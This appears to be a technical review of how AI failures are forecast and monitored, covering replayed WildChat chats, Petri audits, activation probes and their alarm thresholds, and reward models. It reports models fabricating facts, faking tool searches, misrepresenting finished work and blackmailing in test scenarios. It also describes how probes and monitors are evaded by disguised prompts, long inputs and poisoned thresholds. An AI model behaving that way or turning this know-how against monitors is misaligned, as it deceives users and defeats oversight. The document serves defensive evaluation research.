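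A pooled correlation can be high even when a forecast predicts no change, as it was in Williams and colleagues' test of simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts for 20 categories after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecast and actual rates they list have a correlation of 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast, which assumes nothing changed, gives 0.87. In their formal test, too, the simulation was no better overall than this naive forecast. It was more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it had the smaller error in eight.

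The within-category result matters more for choosing between models. A mean rho of 0.57 is well above chance, but many pairs of models are still ranked in the wrong order. In Williams and colleagues' data, comparing two models on WildChat identified the better one 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A threefold error means that if the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in 100,000, but not to detect that an update has doubled a failure rate. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, recent private conversations gave an average error factor of 1.75, against 2.44 for WildChat. The difference is surprisingly small given that the public conversations were two to three years old.

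Testing a new model on WildChat prompts can even reveal failures that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations, because the old conversations supply only the situation the model responds to. For example, GPT-5.1 would use its web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something, a behavior called *calculator hacking*. It did this on WildChat prompts about as often as in real use.

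Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, though, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### Why the average hides agentic failures

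In *agentic* use, a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll linked six categories to agentic use: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking, and concealing uncertainty.

The 37-fold figure for these six categories is hard to reconcile with a threefold average. Even if WildChat had predicted the other 13 categories perfectly, 37-fold errors in these six would put the plain average across all 19 above 12. Yet 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. Probably a few agentic forecasts were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Such errors dominate a plain average but have much less effect on a smoothed or logarithmic one. The threefold figure also excludes o3 and GPT-5. Either way, some agentic forecasts appear to have been useless, but a 37-fold error was not typical.

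The cause is probably the content of WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model has little opportunity to misreport a tool's output when the conversation gives it no reason to use a tool. The average still looks good because 13 of the 19 categories concern ordinary chat, which WildChat represents fairly well.

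That average becomes less relevant as people hand over more work to agents, which can mistakenly delete files or send messages before anyone reads their output. The 37-fold figure may understate the problem because Sheahan and Carroll took the real rates from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are much rarer than in Codex. Nobody has checked WildChat against a service used mainly for agentic work.

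Replaying agentic work is possible, but it requires much more than transcripts. A tool's output depends on files and websites that may have changed since, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools. At first, a detector model comparing a real and an imitated run chose the imitation as the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. That share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and outsiders have no comparable data.

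### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

Suppose a simulation predicts that a failure occurs with probability p, and the failure then turns up in K of N real replies. Williams and colleagues scored the forecast by its average *binomial negative log-likelihood*,

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast made the outcome less surprising. Over many samples, a forecaster gets the lowest loss by giving the true rate. A forecast of zero would have an infinite loss as soon as one failure occurred, so they converted k failures in n replayed replies into a forecast of (k + ½)/(n + 1). Finding no failures in 100,000 replies therefore becomes a forecast of about one in 200,000.

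This rule gives most weight to common failures. If the true rate q is small, a wrong forecast p adds about q ln(q/p) − q + p to the loss. The table applies this formula to three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts and one invented failure, with all figures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Forecast | Real rate | Error factor | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 105 |
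| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 73 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Invented rare failure | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 4 |

Underestimating a rare failure by a factor of 100 affects the score less than half as much as underestimating harassment by a factor of 1.7. If the rare failure were help with a biological weapon, the most important mistake in the table would barely change the score. Williams and colleagues also report error factors, which treat all categories alike, but neither measure accounts for severity.

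The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, even though the researchers already knew about the behavior and had private data. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live system. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Better software won't help with failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing among 100,000 WildChat conversations, but a service with a billion conversations a month would produce a hundred such failures a month. OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition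 to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

### The agreement with Petri

Petri, the auditing tool Anthropic released in October 2025, takes the red-teaming approach. It works much like Bloom, with an auditor model playing the user, but researchers write the scenario instructions themselves and the judge scores each transcript for many kinds of behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The first release had 111 instructions, some designed to bring out power-seeking or resistance to shutdown. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls automated auditing of this kind the best alignment metric so far, though a very imperfect one.

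Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri scores that Leike had published with a simpler WildChat test. They collected replies from 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven models had scores on both tests, although the researchers had to infer some model names on Leike's chart from release dates. The two rankings had a rho of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, the only difference was that one model ranked two places higher on one test than on the other.

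Chance can't plausibly explain this. Neither can a quirk of one judge, since the 15 models ranked in almost the same order when o3 was the judge (rho = 0.971). However, both judges were OpenAI models and may share a bias toward OpenAI's policies.

The agreement is odd because WildChat uses short everyday chats and Petri uses elaborate invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to high-stakes behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as complying too readily or making things up, so that both tests mostly measure those. If the second explanation is right, WildChat would be useful for comparing everyday conduct but would provide little evidence about sabotage or deception.

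Petri's design makes the second explanation plausible. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set to 181 instructions, warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, a mix that is largely arbitrary. An overall score can therefore mainly reflect the behaviours that the scenarios bring out most often. It also hides differences between models. For example, Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, while the GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action nobody had requested.

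Petri's scenarios are also easy to tell from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that, when compared with deployment transcripts, Petri transcripts from audits of reward hacking passed as real 4.6% of the time on average. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8% without significantly changing how often models cheated. This is mildly reassuring about Petri's scores for reward hacking, but doesn't show whether more realistic scenarios would change its scores for other behaviours.

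Release date may explain part of the agreement, since newer models tended to do better on both tests. It could explain all of the agreement only if each ranking had a correlation of about 0.99 (√0.973) with release date.

### "Safetywashing" and the search for a common factor

Researchers suspected that different safety tests measure the same underlying thing before WildChat was used as a test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks merely track general ability. They tabulated 26 chat models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks, standardised each column, and extracted the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

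About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to sycophancy, however, had a correlation of −0.67, so more capable models tended to flatter users more.

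Later work supports a common factor for capability much more than for safety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar analysis on eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and one factor explained only 47%. Three factors, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness and context-dependent harm, together explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), which counts against the idea of one broad safety signal.

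In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 48 benchmarks across 53 models and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Whether two benchmarks both used a language-model judge was a better predictor of agreement between their rankings than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. This suggests a third explanation for the WildChat result. WildChat and Petri both rely on such judges, so some of their agreement may come from what these judges generally score high or low in a response.

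For agents, there is even less sign of a common factor. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Across 21 models, those with more general knowledge did better at ordinary tasks but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (rho = −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour). Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples, because two of their benchmarks had a rho of −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A correlation of 0.973 across 11 models is much less likely to be due to chance, but it could still change with a different selection of models.

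Their method of adjusting for capability would be a useful first check on the WildChat result. It ranks the models on both tests and on capability, removes from each test's ranks the part that capability predicts, and correlates what remains. A researcher could do the same with release date. If the agreement disappeared, the WildChat result would mostly reflect which models are newer or more capable. If the agreement remained, both of Sheahan and Carroll's explanations would still be possible.

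Separating those two explanations requires splitting up Petri's overall score. A researcher could rank the 11 models once using only the scenarios about shutdown or sabotage, and again using only those about everyday failures. WildChat should agree with both rankings if it carries a broad safety signal, but only with the second if the more cautious explanation is right. The best models may tie near zero on the serious scenarios, which would make them hard to rank. Leike reports that agentic misalignment has been at essentially zero in Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

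An experiment on a single model would avoid that problem. Leike attributes the drop to targeted training data, so Anthropic could train one version of a model with that data and one without, then run both on WildChat. If the failure rate on ordinary chats fell along with the serious misbehaviour, the two would probably have a common cause. If only the serious misbehaviour fell, a good WildChat score would be weak evidence that a model is safe in high-stakes situations.

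Researchers could also train a model to behave impeccably in ordinary chat but sabotage oversight under rare conditions. A test on WildChat conversations would almost certainly rank this model among the safest, because few if any of those conversations would meet the conditions. Petri could detect the sabotage only if one of its scenarios met them.

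## Probes: detecting harmful requests and raising alarms

Tests before release find only the failures that their conversations trigger, so developers also monitor their models in use. Probes, which read the model's internal activations, can do this with little compute. Some probes predict whether an attack will work, which would otherwise require generating a reply and judging it. Others flag conversations that should raise an alarm. The usual evidence for both kinds is a high AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one), but a probe with a high AUROC can still do either job badly.

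### A filter that mostly blocks failed attacks

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a harmfulness score that a filter could compute before the model writes anything. The score is based on the model's attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed place before the user's message, recorded how much attention the end of the prompt gave those tokens, and trained a classifier to compute the score from those numbers.

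Luo and colleagues then took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one disguised as a jailbreak. On the plain versions, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.936. Most validations would stop there, but they also had the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer every prompt without the inserted tokens, and a safety classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The disguises made harmful requests more likely to succeed and harder for the score to detect. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%, while the AUROC for harmful intent fell to 0.803.

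Of the 100 disguised harmful prompts, 27 succeeded. The successful prompts mostly scored lower than the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.34).

The table shows how this affects a filter. Luo and colleagues used harmless prompts to set the filter's threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10%. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

| Filter | Failed attacks blocked (of 73) | Successful attacks blocked (of 27) | Harmful answers remaining | Success rate of attacks let through |
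|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27% |
| Harmfulness score, 5% setting | 31 (42.5%) | 4 (14.8%) | 23 | 35% |
| Harmfulness score, 10% setting | 59 (80.8%) | 8 (29.6%) | 19 | 58% |
| Probe trained on outcomes, blocking as many prompts as the 5% setting | 12 | 23 | 4 | 6% |

The 10% setting stops 67 of 100 attacks, but 59 of those would have failed anyway, so the number of blocked attacks overstates how much the setting helps.

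This happens because the score measures intent, which is a property of the prompt, while success also depends on how the target model responds. AUROC for intent compares harmful prompts only with harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how the score orders the harmful prompts. That order was reversed rather than random, probably because a safety-trained model refuses requests it detects as harmful. The harmful prompts it answers therefore tend to be those it failed to detect, and these also get low harmfulness scores. The few plain harmful requests that succeeded scored low too, which fits this explanation and shows that the disguises didn't cause the reversal. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that disguises weaken the features the score relies on and separately change what makes the model comply.

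Turning the score upside down wouldn't help, because harmless prompts generally score lowest of all and the filter would then block ordinary users.

The filter still reduces the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would at the same false-alarm rate. Blocked attacks that would have failed can also help a developer find accounts that keep trying to misuse the model, because a failed attack is as informative about intent as a successful one.

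The main evidence for the reversal rests on 27 successes and on automated labels. A second judge labelled only 14 of the 27 as harmful, but the AUROC was again 0.220. Across seven stronger attack methods and three target models, the results ranged from clear reversals to roughly chance. Successes ranked significantly below failures in 12 of 23 comparisons and significantly above them in none. The comparisons share many of the same requests, so they amount to far fewer than 23 independent tests. Results were near chance for Mistral, which complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests. A harmfulness score may therefore carry no useful information about success, but there is less support for concluding that it will always rank successes below failures.

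### Training on the right label

The model's internal measurements contained the information needed to predict whether an attack would succeed. When Luo and colleagues trained a probe on the same measurements with actual outcomes as labels, it separated successful from failed disguised attacks with an AUROC of 0.930. They kept all versions of each request together in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't score well by memorising requests.

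This probe takes more work to build. Someone has to generate and judge answers for each target model, because the same prompt can succeed against one model and fail against another. Its advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar attacks. Its AUROC was 0.875 when the training data left out a whole family of disguises, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, where the best text-only method reached 0.651. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes trained on attack success did worse than chance on new types of attack. Labelling the right thing is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working when attackers change their methods.

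A probe can also learn an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. When Luo and colleagues applied a mechanical text transformation to only the harmful prompts, the harmfulness score still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of character variety, which ignores meaning, reached nearly 1. When they transformed both groups, the harmfulness score's AUROC fell to about 0.51, which shows that the first comparison had measured whether a prompt was transformed.

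### No guarantee from a substitute label

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) uses a short construction to prove that a perfect AUROC against a substitute label does not guarantee any minimum AUROC against the real behaviour.

Give each item a score drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and let the substitute label be positive when the score is above ½. The score's AUROC against this label is 1. Now let the real behaviour agree with the substitute label with probability a, regardless of the exact score, and be its opposite otherwise. An item with the real behaviour then has a score in the upper half with probability a, and an item without it has a score in the lower half with probability a. Compare one of each:

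- With probability a², the positive item is in the upper half and the negative item in the lower half, so the positive item always scores higher.
- With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half, so the positive item scores higher half the time.
- Otherwise they are in the opposite halves, and the positive item never scores higher.

The AUROC against the real behaviour is therefore

a² + a(1 − a) = a,

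and a can be any number from 0 up to 1. (Xiao uses a slightly different label for the case where it is exactly 1.)

In this construction, a low AUROC requires the two labels to disagree on most items, which a researcher would probably notice. A case closer to Luo and colleagues' experiment is harder to spot. Suppose a score ranks all 1,000 harmful prompts above all 1,000 harmless ones, and ten of the harmful prompts are successful attacks. If those ten have the lowest scores among the harmful prompts, the AUROC is 1 for intent and 0 for success among harmful prompts. For success against all the other prompts, it is about 0.50, because the ten outscore the 1,000 harmless prompts but none of the other 990 harmful ones.

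The proof doesn't show that such failures are typical. Xiao also gives a condition under which a good result carries over. For any set of scores, the share of real positives whose scores fall in the set may differ from the share of substitute positives whose scores do. Let ε₊ be the largest such difference, and define ε₋ in the same way for negatives. The AUROCs against the substitute and the real behaviour then differ by at most ε₊ + ε₋. If ε₊ and ε₋ are both 0.05, an AUROC of 0.95 against the substitute guarantees at least 0.85 against the real behaviour. But checking the condition requires a sample with both labels, and a researcher who has one can measure the AUROC against the real behaviour directly.

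Xiao's own test case is a filter for AI agents that handle email. It compares an agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and flags strong overlap in wording as a sign that a planted instruction is spreading. The filter's AUROC was 0.998 against the stored labels, which depended on whether a fixed phrase appeared. In another test, Xiao counted a reply as dangerous if the next two agents carried out a planted instruction, which was to do a harmless sum. The filter missed 8 of 19 dangerous replies and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones, including every reply that correctly quoted or reused a text as the user had asked. The two tests used different emails, so the change of label may not explain the whole gap.

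### When most alarms are false

A probe with the right label can still make a poor alarm if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112.

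In general, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the probe caught every harmful request, only one alarm in 101 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its original value.

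A probe with only one real alarm in 112 can still be good for choosing which requests a language model should check. The language model then checks only 1% of the traffic, which includes nine tenths of the harmful requests. The same probe is useless for blocking users, because about 111 innocent people would lose access for every attacker.

Computer security had this problem long before language models. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Axelsson with describing it as the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, where a 1% false-alarm rate means thousands of false alarms a day. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks.

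Too many false alarms can also cause missed cases later. Analysts respond by adding exceptions to the detection rules, and an attacker may be able to make an attack match an exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined exceptions based on a file's location or name, and found that an attacker could satisfy 64.1% of them just by choosing the right filename.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, and it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a large share of ordinary users. The following three invented detectors all have an AUROC of 0.95:

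- Detector A scores 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and can't tell the remaining 10% from harmless requests.
- Detector B gives harmful and harmless requests bell curves of equal width, with some overlap.
- Detector C scores 5% of harmless requests above every harmful one and ranks everything else perfectly. A cyber-misuse detector might behave this way if it reacted most strongly to legitimate security testing.

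| Detector (AUROC 0.95 for each) | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.01% false alarms | Share of real alarms at the 0.01% setting, if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| B | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A researcher choosing an alarm needs to know its detection rate at a false-alarm rate the service can handle, such as 1%, 0.1% or lower. The false-alarm rate should be measured on ordinary traffic, and per conversation if a single alarm interrupts the conversation. The detection rate times the expected number of harmful conversations per day gives the daily number of real alarms, and the false-alarm rate times the number of harmless conversations per day gives the daily number of false ones. These counts are easier to judge than the rates alone.

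Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.01%, a test needs about 30,000 harmless conversations, even if the detector flags none of them. Harmless data is usually plentiful, so this is a much smaller obstacle than finding harmful examples.

The rates should also come from counting decisions at the actual threshold. Xiao found that the email filter's published code instead interpolated them between points on a curve for all 21 versions of the filter. For one version, the code reported a false-alarm rate of 50%, but a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

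### An audit of four alarms

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested whether probes with good AUROCs would work as alarms in four settings. In one, an AI agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would follow it. The agent attempted each task ten times. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

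Two other monitors in the same setting instead raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of tasks, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. If the tasks used to set the threshold had resembled the test tasks, a rate as high as 18.7% would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets of tasks probably differed, even though they came from the same benchmark.

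False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an alarm has a 5% chance of going off wrongly at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. In practice the steps are related, so the true figure is usually lower, but a rate measured on single steps still can't say how often an alarm will interrupt a harmless task.

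In a fourth setting, with an agent using a web browser, the AUROC was 0.874, but the researchers set no alarm threshold because they had only 23 independent harmless tasks. Being 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 such tasks, and even a 10% limit takes 29. Reporting zero false alarms instead would have made the result look excellent, even though an alarm that never goes off would also produce zero false alarms.

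In the other two settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor clearly improved it, so the audit doesn't show that probes are bad monitors. At the 5% setting, detection rose from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for requests that the model would refuse. Neither result met the audit's requirement of 80% detection, but that figure was a choice, and a service with no better option might accept 64%.

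One exploratory result suggests that optimising AUROC can also lead to the wrong probe. When the researcher trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more cases (81.1%, up from 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting failed, with detection dropping from 72% to 57%. These results support measuring performance at the threshold, but they don't yet establish a reliable way to improve it.

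### Long inputs to Gemini

Inputs in real use can differ greatly from those in the validation sample. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
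|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The four designs perform similarly on short attacks, so a developer who validated only on short prompts would have little reason to avoid the weighted average, which misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. Averaging dilutes the signal, since a harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to a plain average. Using the highest single token score risks false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt offers many chances for some token to score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues chose the design in the third row, which looks for a short stretch that scores high throughout.

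Training on long prompts also works. It brought the error of a weighted-average probe slightly below that of the chosen design, but training cost 22 times as much. Other changes in the input remain difficult for the chosen probe, which missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks rewritten by a language model to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor on the same prompts, missed 14% and 21%.

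When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because harmless requests far outnumber attacks, a single missed attack can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed that work. But the error rates in their paper come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

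### Thresholds that move when the model is updated

A probe reads one model's activations, and developers update their models often. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a team keeps the same probe and threshold after an update. In each of 18 comparisons on open models, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its successor.

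In the worst case, from the base version of Mistral 7B to the instruction-tuned version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed no more than that in any other comparison. When Llama 3 8B became Llama 3.1 8B, the false-alarm rate more than tripled while the AUROC went from 0.9163 to 0.9161.

If an update raises every score by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold. When harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15% of harmless prompts. In the real updates the spread of the scores changed too, and Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in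 false alarms from the average and spread alone.

False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. In each of those, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, since higher scores push both harmful and harmless prompts over the threshold. The reverse happened once, when the second version of Mistral 7B Instruct replaced the first and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, with almost no change in AUROC. This kind of failure is more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because users complain about frequent false alarms, while a drop in alarms can look like an improvement.

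These figures probably overstate the risk of a routine update. Eight of the 11 large changes came from one group of nine comparisons, nearly all between a base model and the chat model made from it. In the other group, where most of the models were already chat models, only three of nine changed by a factor of two. Shire and Kim point out that the prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the gap.

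Repairing the threshold takes little work and no harmful examples. After the update, the team runs its stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, it brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target on average. The repair doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push it above the score of every harmless one. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

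A threshold can fail in the same way when the model stays the same but its users change. Luo and colleagues set a threshold using harmless prompts from their original data and applied it to a different collection, where it caught 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold set on the new collection's own harmless prompts would have caught 25%, which is still poor.

### A cyber-misuse probe with good results at its threshold

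Some of the strongest evidence for probes comes from the one Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI's model Beam, partly because they report its performance at fixed thresholds. At the 5% setting described earlier, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. At a stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 65.0%.

At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful whole traces and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. At the 1% setting, it caught 80.2% and flagged 1.0%. False alarms were much rarer on 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, at 0.56% for the 5% setting and 0.09% for the 1% setting. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught 80.2% of those, about one alarm in 12 would be real at the 1% setting. Human reviewers could manage that, but the estimate is based on only three false alarms, so the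 true share of real alarms could easily be several times higher or lower.

The probe also did well when tested on whether attacks actually succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated red-teaming system's attacks on Beam, and a separate judge decided which had succeeded. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and went unflagged when the probe was used, so it caught about 93% of the successful attacks. Luo and colleagues' filter caught 15% at a similar nominal setting. The two probes differ in many ways, including the attacks they were tested on, but Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled chunks, which covered the model's harmful assistance as well as users' requests.

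The attacking system received no feedback from the probe, but an attacker who could see which attempts raised an alarm would adapt. An attacker also needs only one undetected success, and in the replay the probe missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, compared with 77 tasks that had a successful attack without the probe.

At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful traces from Alfano and colleagues' synthetic data but 72.7% of those from deployment, so validating it on synthetic data alone would have overstated its performance in deployment. A language-model judge labelled both the training and the test data, so if the probe missed a type of harm that the judge also consistently missed, this would not be counted as an error.

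In one of their tests, ranking monitors by AUROC put the wrong one first. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, against 0.948 to 0.957 for three language-model monitors. But when false-alarm rates were below 10%, all three language models did better than the probe. At its 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged two. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 300 of the probe's alarms would be real, compared with about one in 44 for GLM-5.3 Flash. The language model costs far more to run, so using it to check the probe's alarms could make more sense than replacing the probe.

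### Training with only a few examples

Researchers have a million labelled chunks for cyber misuse because they can generate attacks. For rarer problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, they may have only a few confirmed cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes learn to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples.

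Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes did better on average when trained on all the available negative examples than when most were discarded to match the number of positives. With one to ten positives, using 1,750 negatives for the spam task raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 9.3 percentage points. On the honesty task, with 340 negatives, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC almost disappeared.

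Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model raised the average detection rate at 1% false alarms by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling them with real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated emails made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of those emails. Larger models generally needed fewer positives, which is encouraging if the trend continues.

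Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so these results may not carry over to deception that a model is trying to hide. The extra negatives also had mixed effects on text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training. With one to ten positive examples, the average AUROC rose by 0.012, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 3.1 points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure these detection rates because they had plenty of other positives to test on. A team with only ten confirmed cases of deception would have too few. If it trained a probe on seven of them and the probe caught the remaining three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%.

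## Reward models: benchmark accuracy and the models they train

Probes and judges score existing text, but a reward model also influences the text it scores next, because developers train language models to produce whatever earns a high reward.

Developers who pick a reward model from a benchmark make two substitutions. The reward model replaces people's judgments of individual responses, and its benchmark accuracy replaces the result of training a language model with it. Developers make the second substitution because of cost. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the real test of a reward model is whether it produces a good language model, but that training and evaluating a new language model for every candidate is prohibitively expensive.

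Benchmark accuracy is usually the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Like Kendall's tau, it weights errors on extreme and ordinary responses equally.

### How searching for high scores makes rare errors common

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible but gets a top score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. It then orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But it picks a terrible response whenever at least one of the N samples is terrible, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

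| Samples per prompt (N) | Chance of picking a terrible response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

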